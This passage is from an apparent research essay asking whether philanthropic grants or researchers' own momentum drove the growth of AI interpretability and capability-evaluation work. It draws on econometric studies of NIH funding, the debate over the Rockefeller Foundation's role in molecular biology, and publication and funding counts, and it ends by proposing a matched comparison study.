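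Berger has warned his staff against thinking that they have all the answers and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". He wants them to take responsibility for big problems while respecting what grantees know better. But Mendel says he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals by writing calls for them, pitching research plans, and steering applicants towards more ambitious or better-targeted projects. Gross and Agrawal seem to have welcomed this. A researcher who needs the money may find it harder to turn down a grantmaker's suggestion, and the finished proposal won't show whose idea it was.

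## Methods for separating the effect of funding from momentum

Economists who study government science have much better data on the effects of grants than anyone has for AI safety. The US National Institutes of Health keeps records of the applicants it rejects and mostly follows fixed rules about whom to fund. Economists have used these records to estimate how many additional papers and patents a grant produces, and how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topic. Historians try to answer the same questions from letters, proposals and dates.

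### Applicants just above and just below the line

An NIH panel scores each application for a standard research grant, and the agency usually funds the best-scored ones first until the money runs out. Applicants who narrowly won a grant should otherwise be very similar to those who narrowly missed one. If the winners then publish more, the grant is the likely reason.

In a method called *regression discontinuity*, economists plot how much each applicant later published against the score their application received. Applicants with better scores may publish more because they are better researchers, which gives the plot a gradual slope. Ability shouldn't change suddenly at the cutoff for funding, so a jump there suggests an effect of the money.

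In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied all applications for standard NIH grants from 1980 to 2000, including unsuccessful ones. The NIH sometimes funds an application that misses the funding cutoff or passes over one that meets it, so they used an applicant's position relative to the cutoff to predict who would get a grant. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%, which implies that a typical applicant near the cutoff would have published about 14 papers without the grant.

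Most of the rejected applicants probably kept doing research, which could explain why the return on $1.7 million seems so poor. Jacob and Lefgren thought the small effect made sense if scientists who are turned down for an NIH grant find money elsewhere, as some grantees later did after the FTX collapse. In that case, they compared having an NIH grant with having the next best source of money, and having no money at all could be far worse.

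The method assumes that luck mostly decides which applicants fall on which side of the funding line. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* supports this. Among funded applications with scores in the top 20%, a score one percentile worse was associated with only 0.13 fewer publications, and scores explained about 1% of the differences in productivity. A gap of a few percentiles was therefore a poor guide to which of two applicants would be more productive. But the study covered only funded applications, so it doesn't show that the same is true just below the line.

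Regression discontinuity also requires the funder to follow the reviewers' scores fairly closely. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* examines an NIH fellowship for young scientists, where staff can depart from the reviewers' ranking when they choose the winners. If staff pick the best of the borderline applicants, the winners were already stronger than the losers before they received the funding. The paper concludes that the method does not fit many systems of science funding for this reason.

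Even a perfect comparison of applicants just above and just below the funding line measures a grant's effect only for applicants near that line. The effect may be much larger for a newcomer with an odd idea and no other funder, or much smaller for a famous professor whom every funder wants to support.

### Before and after, with a comparison group

Applicants on the two sides of a funding line may have published different amounts before they applied. A second method, *difference-in-differences*, allows for this by comparing how much each group changed:

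effect = (F₁ − F₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

F₀ and F₁ are the funded group's output before and after the grant, and C₀ and C₁ are the comparison group's output in the same two periods.

Here is an invented example. A funder pays ten researchers and narrowly rejects ten others. Each group published 10 papers in the three years before the decision. In the three years after it, the results are as follows:

| Group | Papers before | Papers after | Increase |
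|---|---|---|---|
| Funded researchers | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Near-miss applicants | 10 | 22 | 12 |

The effect is

(30 − 10) − (22 − 10) = 8 papers.

Applicants who narrowly missed getting a grant also increased their output by 12 papers, so 12 of the funded group's 20 extra papers reflect momentum and the other 8 are due to the grants.

Comparing growth in funded and unfunded groups gives the effect of funding only if the two would have grown equally without the grants. Researchers usually check whether the groups were growing at the same rate before the grants. Similar earlier growth is reassuring, but it can't prove that the groups would have continued to grow at the same rate.

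*Selection* would make the estimate of the grants' effect too high. Suppose the funder picked applicants it recognised were about to do well, and this group would have published 26 papers without the grants. The grants then added only four papers, and the other four in the estimate come from the funder's choice of applicants.

*Replacement money* would make it too low. Suppose some of the near-miss applicants found another donor, and without that donor the group would have published 17 papers instead of 22. Assume again that the two groups were equally promising. Compared with having no money, the grants added

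(30 − 10) − (17 − 10) = 13 papers.

Both 8 and 13 can be right because they measure different effects. If the funded researchers could have turned to the second donor instead, this funder added 8 papers to their output, and having any funding added 13. As with the FTX collapse, neither figure includes the losses of anyone the second donor would otherwise have supported.

Selection and replacement can also occur together, and the errors they cause can offset each other. If, without any funding, the near-miss applicants would have published 17 papers and the funded researchers four more, the funded group would have published 21. The money therefore added 9 papers. The original answer of 8 is nearly right, but only because two large errors almost cancel out.

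Comparing funded applicants with those who narrowly missed funding requires a decision about how to measure growth. Suppose the funded group grew from 10 papers to 30, while the near-miss group grew from 5 to 11. Subtracting the increases gives an effect of 20 − 6 = 14 papers. But the near-miss group grew by a factor of 2.2. At that rate the funded group would have reached 22 papers without the grant, which gives an effect of 30 − 22 = 8. Neither calculation is always better. In a young field where everyone's output is multiplying, the two estimates can differ by more than the grant's actual effect.

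### What happened to American stem-cell research

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) applied difference-in-differences to a policy change. In 1998 James Thomson's group in Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any kind of cell in the body. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would fund research on existing cell lines but not on new ones. Private donors and state governments could still fund research on any line.

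Furman and colleagues compared stem-cell research with research on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. They chose it because it was a similar subject that the policy didn't affect. American scientists had pioneered both subjects in 1998, and laboratories rarely worked on both. Counting American stem-cell papers before and after the announcement would not have been enough, because other countries were expanding their research anyway.

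The researchers then made the comparison in four steps:

1. They took 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference.
2. For each year up to 2007, they counted the later papers that cited these early ones, as a measure of how much research built on them.
3. They divided the later papers into American ones and foreign ones, and measured how the gap between the two changed after 2000.
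4. They compared the change in stem-cell research with the change in RNA interference. If the American share had fallen equally in both subjects, the policy would not have been to blame.

In 2002 and 2003, American stem-cell research was an estimated 59% below the level expected from foreign research and the comparison with RNA interference. The shortfall averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was too small to distinguish from zero.

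Most of the recovery came from scientists who could find other money. Output at the 25 leading American universities dropped in 2002 and 2003 but recovered almost completely, while other American institutions recovered only in part. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004, with about $50 million from donors by 2006, and several Harvard scientists kept separate laboratories so that federal money wouldn't pay for work it wasn't allowed to fund. Americans who collaborated with foreign scientists also did better than those who worked only with other Americans.

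Replacement money arrived here too, but it took about three years and mostly helped people at rich universities. A study that began in 2007 might have suggested that the restriction made no difference, while one that ended in 2003 might have suggested that it had permanently ruined the field in America.

The timing is also a problem, because American output was already about 51% lower than expected in 2001, although Bush didn't announce the policy until August and a project typically took six months to a year to produce a paper. Furman and colleagues think the uncertainty that followed the 2000 election discouraged scientists before there was any policy. This is plausible, but it means the study measured the effect of that uncertainty as well as that of the funding rule.

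The policy also may not have been a cut. The Clinton administration had invited applications for this research but never paid out any grants, so Bush's policy provided the first federal money for it. Scientists lost funding only compared with what they had expected. Expected money can matter as much as money received, since researchers may hire people before it arrives.

Research on adult and animal stem cells seems closer to the subject than RNA interference, but the researchers rejected it as their main comparison group because scientists could easily move into it from work on human embryonic cells. Each move would lower output in one group and raise it in the other, so the gap between them would count the same scientist twice. Money that the policy diverted could distort the comparison in the same way.

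### Windfalls that have nothing to do with a topic's promise

The selection effect can apply to whole subjects as well as individual applicants. After the cancer drug Gleevec showed that blocking a cell's internal signals could treat leukaemia, governments and drug companies had good reason to spend more on cell signalling. If patents on cell signalling then increased, it would be a mistake to attribute the whole increase to government spending.

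*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) looked for cases where a topic received extra money by luck. This was possible because the NIH splits its funding decisions between two groups. About 180 committees, each specialising in a kind of science, rank the applications. The NIH's 27 institutes and centres, most of which specialise in a disease or a part of the body, then each combine the rankings from many committees into one list and fund the applications in order.

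This makes it hard for an institute to favour a fashionable subject. To fund the 20 best cancer applications in cell signalling, the National Cancer Institute would first have to fund the 19 best cancer applications from every other committee, which it probably couldn't afford.

The researchers looked at applications in a narrow band around each institute's funding line and assumed that luck decided which half succeeded. In an example from their paper, the band contains ten cancer applications, each asking for $2 million:

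| Topic | Applications in the band | Expected funding | Actual funding | Windfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell signalling | 5 | $5 million | $4 million | −$1 million |
| Tumour physiology | 5 | $5 million | $6 million | +$1 million |

Cell signalling lost $1 million and tumour physiology gained $1 million, even though neither had become more promising. If topics that gain money this way later produce more patents than those that lose it, the extra money is the likely cause.

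Azoulay and colleagues linked NIH grants to the papers that acknowledged them, and then linked those papers to the drug and biotechnology companies' patents that cited them. These links alone would not rule out crowding out, because a company might have paid for the same research itself. So they also counted patents that cited similar papers, whoever had funded them. If NIH money had only replaced private money, the total number of patents in the area would have stayed the same.

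An extra $10 million for a research area led to about 2.7 more company patents, or roughly one for every two or three grants. Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address, so measuring benefits only in the funded subject would have missed much of the effect. A summary by NBER, an American economic research organisation, puts the total benefit of the 2.7 patents to companies and consumers at $13.9 million to $30.2 million. This estimate is rough because patent values are hard to measure and a few patents are worth far more than the rest.

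Jacob and Lefgren found that a grant barely changed how much a scientist published, while Azoulay and colleagues found that grants clearly increased how much companies invented. These results are compatible because a rejected scientist may find another source of money and publish almost as many papers, leaving that source with less to give to others. Comparing two individuals misses those indirect losses, but counting the output of a whole research area includes some of them.

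The windfall method depends on the borderline applications being equally good across topics. If the tumour physiology applications in the example were better than those in cell signalling, the extra $1 million would not be luck. Azoulay and colleagues reduced this risk by allowing for lasting differences between topics and for changes over time in each disease and each kind of science.

The method also needs many applications and a funder that follows its own ranking. The researchers left out targeted calls, which ask for applications on a chosen subject, because special committees judge those applications outside the normal process. Their estimate therefore applies to research that scientists proposed on their own initiative. Targeted calls might produce more or less for the same money.

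### How much it costs to change a scientist's topic

Funders issue targeted calls hoping that scientists will change direction to get the money. According to LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), the NIH and most other science agencies have long assumed that scientists do this, and targeted calls have become more popular. But a call can also attract people who were already working on the subject, in which case the money supports existing momentum.

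*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses NIH funding calls to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction. The calls differ in how much they offer and in how close they are to each scientist's earlier research. The more extra money it takes to get scientists to apply for distant topics, the harder it must be for them to change direction.

The calculation has to include competition, since a larger grant attracts more applicants. If ten equally good scientists compete for $1 million, each can expect $100,000. If the grant and the number of applicants both double, each can still expect only $100,000. The appeal of a call may therefore grow by less than the sum a funder announces.

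Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the result from an early draft of the paper. Getting a scientist to change topic by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small difference, required four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year. If quadrupling the funding adds $1 million a year, the starting point was about $333,000 a year. The abstract of the published version omits the figure, stating only that a small change of direction takes "a substantial amount of funding in expectation".

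The American Economic Association's summary, *Nudging science in new directions*, likewise reports that scientists responded much more to calls close to their existing work. This suggests that most of the money in a typical call goes to people who didn't have to change much. Such a call may still increase research on its subject, but mainly by paying for more of what its grantees already did.

Targeted calls may still be worth the cost. In the draft, Myers found that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about the same. In the published version, he thought the extra cost might be more than offset because more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants. He based this partly on a comparison of grants for the same disease and kind of science in the same year, as he explains in an appendix.

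If more productive scientists apply to a call for proposals, some of its apparent success is due to their ability. They might have done equally good research on a different subject with ordinary grants. The public may still gain if the new subject is more important, but the number of papers doesn't show whether it is.

Applicants to a call for proposals, such as Open Philanthropy's in 2021, may also change their wording without changing their research. Detecting this would require comparing the research that both funded and rejected applicants published before and after the call.

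The price Myers found may not apply to other kinds of researcher. A biologist who changes topic may have to replace trained staff, laboratory animals and equipment. A student who hasn't chosen a speciality has much less to give up, so may move for a small stipend. Estimates based on established scientists could therefore understate funders' ability to steer a young field.

### Letters, proposals and the origins of molecular biology

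Historians can study cases that are too few or too unusual for statistics. They read what researchers and funders wrote at the time, and put it in order:

1. Find the earliest record of the researcher working on the idea or planning to.
2. Find the first contact with the funder, which may be long before the grant.
3. Compare successive drafts of the proposal to see what changed after the funder commented.
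4. Find out what similar people did when the funder turned them down.

If a scientist was committed to a subject before meeting the funder, the idea can't have come from the funding. If the proposal changed after the funder asked for something different, and the research then changed too, the funder probably had some influence.

The best-known dispute of this kind is about Warren Weaver, a mathematician who became director of natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation in 1932. He spent much of its science budget on bringing the methods of physics and chemistry into biology. In the foundation's report for 1938, he called the new field "molecular biology". Many of the people who later won Nobel prizes for research in the field had received Rockefeller money.

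In *The Management of Science*, a 1976 article in *Minerva*, the historian Robert Kohler used the foundation's archives to study how Weaver ran the programme, and he gave Weaver a good deal of credit. In Kohler's account, Weaver kept in close touch with scientists, chose the people and techniques he wanted to support instead of only waiting for good applications, and managed his grants as parts of one programme.

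Linus Pauling is probably the best example of a scientist whom Weaver influenced. Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, had made his name with the structures of minerals and other fairly simple substances. As he later remembered it, Weaver told him that the foundation was more interested in biological substances. By the mid-1930s Pauling was studying haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. But he worked near some of the world's leading geneticists and might have become interested in biology without Weaver.

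The physicist Max Delbrück came to the same institute in 1937 on a Rockefeller fellowship and later helped found the genetics of viruses. But he had already co-written a well-known paper on genes and mutation in Berlin in 1935. The fellowship gave him time and a place to learn more biology, but it did not cause his move from physics to biology, which he had already begun on his own.

Pnina Abir-Am argued in *Social Studies of Science* in 1982 that historians had given the foundation too much credit for the rise of molecular biology. She argued that Weaver's programme mostly moved instruments and techniques from physics into biology, and gave physical scientists more power over which biological questions mattered, which she did not consider the same as creating the field.

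Part of Abir-Am's evidence was an institute that the foundation would not pay for. In the 1930s the biochemist Joseph Needham and his friends in Cambridge wanted to create an institute that would combine biology with mathematics, physics and chemistry, but the foundation gave only smaller grants to some of them. If Weaver had mainly wanted new ideas about life at the molecular level, Abir-Am could reasonably ask why he didn't do more for a group that had them.

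The Cambridge group resembles the near-miss applicants in a statistical study, but it is only one case. Needham later devoted himself to the history of Chinese science, largely for personal reasons, so we can't infer from his career what the institute would have achieved. The refusal is better evidence of what the foundation preferred to fund than of its effect on science.

Four replies appeared in the same journal in 1984. Robert Olby, who had written a history of the discovery of DNA's structure, wrote about Weaver's support for Pauling and for William Astbury, who used X-rays in Leeds to study the structure of wool and other fibres. Edward Yoxen doubted that moving techniques into biology had been as central to the programme as Abir-Am claimed. John Fuerst discussed what counts as molecular biology and what counts as a policy, and Ditta Bartels asked whether the programme had succeeded.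 Abir-Am answered them in an article, dismissing "apologetic history" in its title.

The disagreement was partly about definitions. If molecular biology is the study of the structure of large biological molecules, Weaver's support for X-ray studies and other physical methods was very important. If it is the study of how genes store and pass on information, the foundation's part is harder to establish, since much of that research came after the war, when governments were paying for far more science. By 1953, when James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in Cambridge, Britain's Medical Research Council was supporting Crick's unit, though the foundation had earlier helped its leader, Max Perutz.

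The list of Nobel prizes is weak evidence for either side, since Weaver was trying to choose excellent scientists.

Archives are also biased. Weaver had to convince the foundation's trustees that his programme was coherent and successful, so his reports may make it look more deliberate than it was. Large foundations also tend to keep better records than the applicants they reject.

For these reasons, historians can make a much stronger case about a particular decision than about the size of a programme's effect. Weaver probably influenced Pauling's choice of topic, while Delbrück appears to have chosen his own. But historians can't determine from this evidence how much later molecular biology would have developed if the Rockefeller Foundation had funded astronomy instead.

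## What the tests show for evaluations and interpretability

The records suggest that interpretability would have grown quickly without philanthropic grants, and that independent tests of dangerous capabilities depended more on those grants. Neither finding is strong, because the evidence consists of dates, rough yearly counts and the careers of a few people.

### Five predictions

The record should look different if grants caused most of the growth in these two areas than if researchers' own momentum did. The last column of the table also covers growth that companies and governments paid for, since that would have happened without philanthropists.

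| Question | If grants drove the growth | If it would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Which came first, money or results? | Growth speeds up after the first grants | Important results and fast growth come before the grants |
| Did grantees change topic? | Many moved into the area to get the money | Most were already working in it |
| What happened when grants fell? | Output stalled one to three years later | Output kept growing |
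| Did unfunded groups grow as fast? | Funded groups pulled ahead of similar unfunded ones | Both grew at similar rates |
| Did new organisations depend on one donor? | Most got their early money from one philanthropist | Most had several backers, or investors or a government |

### Papers, people and organisations by year

| Year | Mechanistic interpretability preprints | All AI safety preprints | Safety papers at three conferences | Interpretability organisations | Evaluations organisations |
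|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | Not given | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | 48 | 3 | 0 |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 101 | 4 | 3 |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 370 | 10 | 3 |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 744 | 10 | 3 |

The preprint figures come from *A genealogy of AI safety*, which searched arXiv, an online archive of papers, often posted before a journal or conference has accepted them. The interpretability search used terms such as "mechanistic interpretability", "sparse autoencoder" and "probing". It left out "interpretability" on its own because that term had brought in a lot of general machine-learning research. A separate search covered AI safety as a whole and counted each paper once.

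The conference figures come from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. The last two columns are totals based on the founding dates in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The date used for METR is 2023, although its team started inside ARC a year earlier.

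Papers on evaluations are harder to count, because METR, the government institutes and the companies publish many of their test results as reports on particular models, which they don't submit to conferences. The conference study, which misses these reports, found only 55 papers on dangerous capabilities in all eight years, with essentially none at first, compared with 657 on interpretability.

Staff counts exist for only a few dates. Anthropic guessed in April 2024 that there were 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) estimated more than 100 people in evaluations, more than 100 in interpretability, and between 10 and 50 working on sparse autoencoders. The September 2025 list has 100 people in evaluations and 122 in interpretability. These counts are not a reliable measure of how fast interpretability grew, because each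 source defined the field differently and the review was based on only about an hour of work per entry.

Even the paper counts depend heavily on which database is searched. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched Scopus, a commercial database of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 papers from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. The preprint search found 11 times as many for 2024. From 2022 to 2024, the Scopus count rose almost eightfold, while the preprint count rose about threefold.

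Interpretability did not grow faster than the rest of AI safety. From 2021 to 2025, its preprints multiplied by 9.5, while AI safety preprints as a whole multiplied by 11. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), which uses a different sample, interpretability and related work also fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. The 2020 figure may rest on very few papers, since 19 out of 34 would give exactly that percentage.

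Interpretability research didn't outgrow research on language models either. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, examined 80,814 papers from five conferences. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their extracted keywords. In 2025, 3,720 did, at least an elevenfold increase. Interpretability preprints increased eightfold from 2022 to 2025.

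Khanbayov and Kurban found that AI topics often stay marginal for years and then grow rapidly within one to three. The number of papers on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. AI safety philanthropists had no particular interest in that subject, so a topic can grow as steeply as interpretability did without their funding. Interpretability might still have grown less without it, since researchers could have used the new models for many other things.

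### Early results and changes of topic

Dates are the strongest evidence about how interpretability research began. Olah's team published its first Circuits article in March 2020, and the number of interpretability preprints doubled between 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy made the first awards from its alignment call in April 2022. Later grants could have sped up this growth, but they can't have started it.

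In evaluations, funding came before the notable work in some cases but not in others. SWE-bench came out before Open Philanthropy announced its benchmark call, and METR was well known before it had much money. But Apollo and FutureHouse received grants months before they published their first notable tests. Two cases on each side are weak evidence, especially since recipients may start work when they expect a grant.

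The evidence on whether researchers changed topic is much weaker. Of the five interpretability researchers on the March 2024 list of recipients from the 2021 call, Bau and Fong already worked in the area, while Grosse moved closer to it, perhaps for reasons other than the funding. If we count his move as a change of topic, one of these three switched. With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 91%.

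Looking up the other two would not help much. Suppose that none of the five had changed topic. If each grantee really had a 45% chance of switching, all five would still stay put

0.55⁵ ≈ 5% of the time.

Even a unanimous result would therefore leave open the possibility that the call moved two grantees in five.

Funding probably influenced a larger share of newcomers than of established researchers. About a third of one MATS cohort said that without the fellowship they would have taken classes or had a technology job unrelated to alignment. These are fellows' guesses about what they would have done, but they come from dozens of people. This test gives moderate evidence that funding influenced people entering the field, and almost no reliable evidence about established researchers.

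### What happened when Open Philanthropy's grants fell

As of an October 2024 count of its public records, Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants outside evaluations were on track to fall 83% from 2022 to 2024, while interpretability preprints more than tripled. This seems to be good evidence that interpretability research had momentum, but there are several reasons for caution.

The real fall was smaller, because the records left out some of the money. Open Philanthropy also kept funding MATS, so new people kept entering interpretability while grants for research projects dwindled. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were also investing heavily in the field. If company money replaced philanthropic money, the increase in papers would show that interpretability could do without Open Philanthropy, but not that it could do without funding.

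Another possible explanation is the delay between grants and papers. Researchers who won grants in April 2022 could spend the money over about two years, so they could still have been producing papers with it in 2024. If those papers were keeping the total up, growth should have slowed in 2025, because most of the 2022 money had probably run out by then. Applications for the next large call closed only in April 2025, too late for its grants to have paid for many of that year's papers.

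Growth in the number of preprints sped up each year, from a factor of 1.5 in 2023 to 2.1 in 2024 and 2.6 in 2025. Some grantees may have received their money late, but the delay would have to be very long for grants from 2022 to explain the fastest growth of the period, in 2025.

The size of the increase also limits how much of it Open Philanthropy's project grants can explain. If half of the 81 interpretability preprints in 2022 had depended on these grants, and none that depended on them had appeared in 2024, the other half would have had to grow from about 40 to 257, more than sixfold. Whatever happened to the grantees, most of the new papers needed another source of money or labour.

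This is moderately strong evidence that the growth of interpretability did not depend on new project grants. It is weaker evidence about the effect of earlier funding for training people and building free tools, which could have made papers cheaper to produce for years afterwards.

The same test is impossible for evaluations. Open Philanthropy's spending on them rose during the period, so there was no cut whose effects anyone could measure.

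### Growth outside the funded groups

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* comes closest to linking papers to funders. It searched about 2,300 safety papers for the names of known safety organisations, training programmes and donors, then used a language model to check whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgment or just a mention. Open Philanthropy appears as a funder in 120 papers (about 5%), the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8.

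In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 with available text did. The share of the additional papers with such a link is

(150 − 5) ÷ (954 − 9) ≈ 15%.

The study estimates that it missed about a tenth of the organisations' links to papers, and correcting for that raises the figure only to about 17%. The list also includes AI companies, so philanthropists were behind even fewer. (BlueDot, an Open Philanthropy grantee, paid for the study, but the result hardly flatters its funder.)

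Most of the growth in safety papers at these conferences therefore came from people with no visible connection to the organised AI safety field. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a group at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that tracks research, uses an even broader definition and lists three established institutions, Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, as the largest producers of AI safety articles. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that such articles make up 2% of all AI research.

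Interpretability had its own academic roots. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) used 185,384 publications from 2018 to 2023 and a survey of 138 people to study how interpretability and related analysis had influenced research on language processing. Many researchers in that tradition would have had reason to study the new language models even if they had never heard of AI safety.

But dependence on funded groups should also fall if Open Philanthropy "jumpstarted" the field, as Berger claims. If a funder pays for the first papers and other people then become interested in the subject, the funder's share of the output should shrink. An interpretability researcher at an ordinary university could use SAELens and Neuronpedia, two tools that grants helped pay for, and still count as unfunded. A study of which papers unfunded researchers cite could help distinguish the two accounts.

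The comparison also combines professors, students and companies, and doesn't separate interpretability from other safety research. It is good evidence about where safety papers came from, but only weak evidence about whether a funded interpretability group grew faster than it would have without its grant.

### Who the new organisations depended on

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 13 organisations in evaluations and interpretability. Open Philanthropy was clearly the main early donor to one of them, Apollo. The British government founded the AI Security Institute, and investors paid for Anthropic and Goodfire. METR had several philanthropic donors. David Bau's group received Open Philanthropy grants, but it belongs to a university.

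Small donors backed two of the newer interpretability groups. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists $700,050 in announced funding for Timaeus in 2023 and 2024 from Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and EA Funds, which houses the Long-Term Future Fund. Simplex, which studies what a system must keep track of to predict what comes next, received $74,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

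That accounts for eight of the 13. The early finances of the other five are less clear, and the review lists only a question mark as the funding for the line of research that includes Max Tegmark's group at MIT. Even if all five had depended on Open Philanthropy, it would have been the main early donor to six of the 13.

This is fairly good evidence against dependence on one donor, and *A genealogy of AI safety* is probably wrong to claim that interpretability "still leans almost entirely on a single funder". It is weaker evidence against dependence on philanthropy in general, because METR, Apollo, Timaeus and Simplex all began with donations, and METR and Apollo were the only evaluations organisations on the list independent of government.

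The list also includes only organisations that raised money from some source, and none of the 13 had closed by September 2025. It would leave out a team that wanted to test models in 2022, failed to raise its first $200,000 and went back to ordinary jobs. Such teams would be the best evidence that funding mattered.

### What the records leave out

Missing grants can produce very misleading results. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds only $1.04 million in individual grants for interpretability and concludes that research attention ran about 37 times ahead of what the money would predict. But Open Philanthropy's grants to Bau's university and Atticus Geiger's group alone come to $1.3 million. The interpretability researchers in the 2021 call may have shared another $3.4 million. EleutherAI, a non-profit that does interpretability research on openly available models, had $2.6 million, though some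 of its backers were companies. With these additions the total is about $7.3 million, and the gap shrinks to

37 × 1.04 ÷ 7.3 ≈ 5 times.

The same source lists $96.7 million in grants for evaluations, nearly all of it from 2024 and 2025. More than two-thirds of that is budgets for the Canadian, Australian and European government bodies, some of them spread over four or five years. The total includes only $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, although Open Philanthropy's known awards from the benchmark call total $19.2 million. A reader relying on these figures would wrongly conclude that governments paid for almost all evaluations work.

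These mistakes are easy to make because even the largest funder's records are incomplete. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts $177 million from Open Philanthropy when it adds up individual grants and about $305 million when it uses yearly totals. Berger has warned that the public database gives an "increasingly inaccurate picture" of Open Philanthropy's work, and said that the organisation might drop it because Good Ventures publishes nearly the same one.

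Papers don't reliably name their funders. The conference study covered only the first page and the start of the acknowledgments, so it could miss a credit in an appendix. A fellow may thank MATS without naming the donors who paid for the fellowship. MATS led 48 of the conference papers, more than any other organisation. Adding these to the 120 that credit Open Philanthropy would raise the total to at most 168, or 7%. People who build software or organise a training programme may not be mentioned at all.

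Headcounts, by contrast, can include the same person several times. MATS paid for a map of the whole field in early 2026. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by the contractor who gathered the data, reports the same names at several organisations, in some cases because funders had taken advisory or leadership roles at groups they supported. Budgets can overlap too. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for example, manages money for other groups and also works on risks unrelated to AI.

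The number of papers may be a poor measure of progress. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, most of which its creator thought were not substantive. In the creator's view, universities reward people for publishing something new whether or not it reduces the danger from AI. If so, some of the growth in interpretability papers comes from researchers advancing their careers, and paper counts could understate the value of a grant that produced one very useful method.

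The most important missing records are Open Philanthropy's refusals, without which outsiders can't compare its grantees with people who narrowly missed.

### A study that could be done now

Researchers could still run a much better test using public information. It would have two parts, because interpretability has enough funded people for a statistical comparison but evaluations doesn't.

The interpretability sample would include about 100 people who received their first philanthropic grant or MATS fellowship between 2022 and mid-2024 and had already posted at least one machine-learning paper. One MATS cohort had about 23 fellows in mechanistic interpretability, so 100 is realistic across all the funders.

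The comparison group would include two people for each funded person, neither with any known philanthropic support. Both would be at the same career stage as the funded person and at a similar kind of institution, and would have published a similar number of papers on similar topics before the award. The researchers would draw them from all of machine learning, because choosing only people who later published on interpretability would guarantee that everyone in the comparison group had stayed in or entered the field. The database of 4,000 papers would be a poor source because it grew from about 350 initial papers by adding others that cited at least three of them, which favours people who were already well connected.

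The main outcome would be whether each person published on interpretability in the two years after the award. The study would also record their total number of papers, the share on interpretability, and whether they worked in the area at the end. Whoever sorted the papers by topic should not see the acknowledgments, because knowing who had a grant could influence the sorting.

If about half the people in each group continue, a study can expect to detect a difference four times out of five when it is at least

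2.8 × √(0.25/n₁ + 0.25/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. With 100 funded people and 200 matches, that is about 17 percentage points. With the five grantees of the 2021 call and ten matches, it would be roughly 77 points, so only an enormous effect would show up.

| Result | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| Funded people were already pulling ahead before the award, and the gap did not widen faster afterwards | The funding account, since the funders were picking people who would have done well anyway |
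| The two groups stay in interpretability at nearly the same rate | A large effect of funding, though a difference of five or ten points could go unnoticed |
| A gap of 17 points or more opens only after the award and lasts after the money runs out | The momentum account |
| A gap opens, then closes by the third year | The idea that grants created lasting growth, and also the idea that they did nothing |
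| Funded people publish more on interpretability but no more in total | The idea that grants added research, since they mostly changed its subject |

To check the matching, the researchers could look at papers posted in the first three months after an award. A grant is unlikely to have produced papers that early, so a large difference between grantees and their matches would mean the funders had chosen stronger people. The researchers should also note which matches got jobs at AI companies, because a comparison with someone at Anthropic would not show what happens to people without funding.

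**Evaluations.** This part would compare benchmarks instead of people. For each of the 17 known awards from Open Philanthropy's benchmark call, the researchers would find two benchmarks that tested a similar skill and were released at about the same time by other groups without Open Philanthropy's money. They would then count how many companies and government institutes used each benchmark within a year. If the unfunded benchmarks were just as widely used, that would count against the call. If hardly any comparable benchmarks existed for some skills, the funder probably added something that nobody else would have provided. With only 17 awards, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 42 points or more, so the individual cases might be more informative than the average.

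The interpretability part would exclude people who had never published before their first grant, and they may have benefited the most. Only rejected applicants would be a fair comparison for them. MATS and Coefficient Giving could give an independent researcher their reviewers' scores and the names of applicants they narrowly rejected, on condition that no individual could be identified in the results. Comparing grantees with those applicants would also guard against selection effects better than matching people by their earlier papers.
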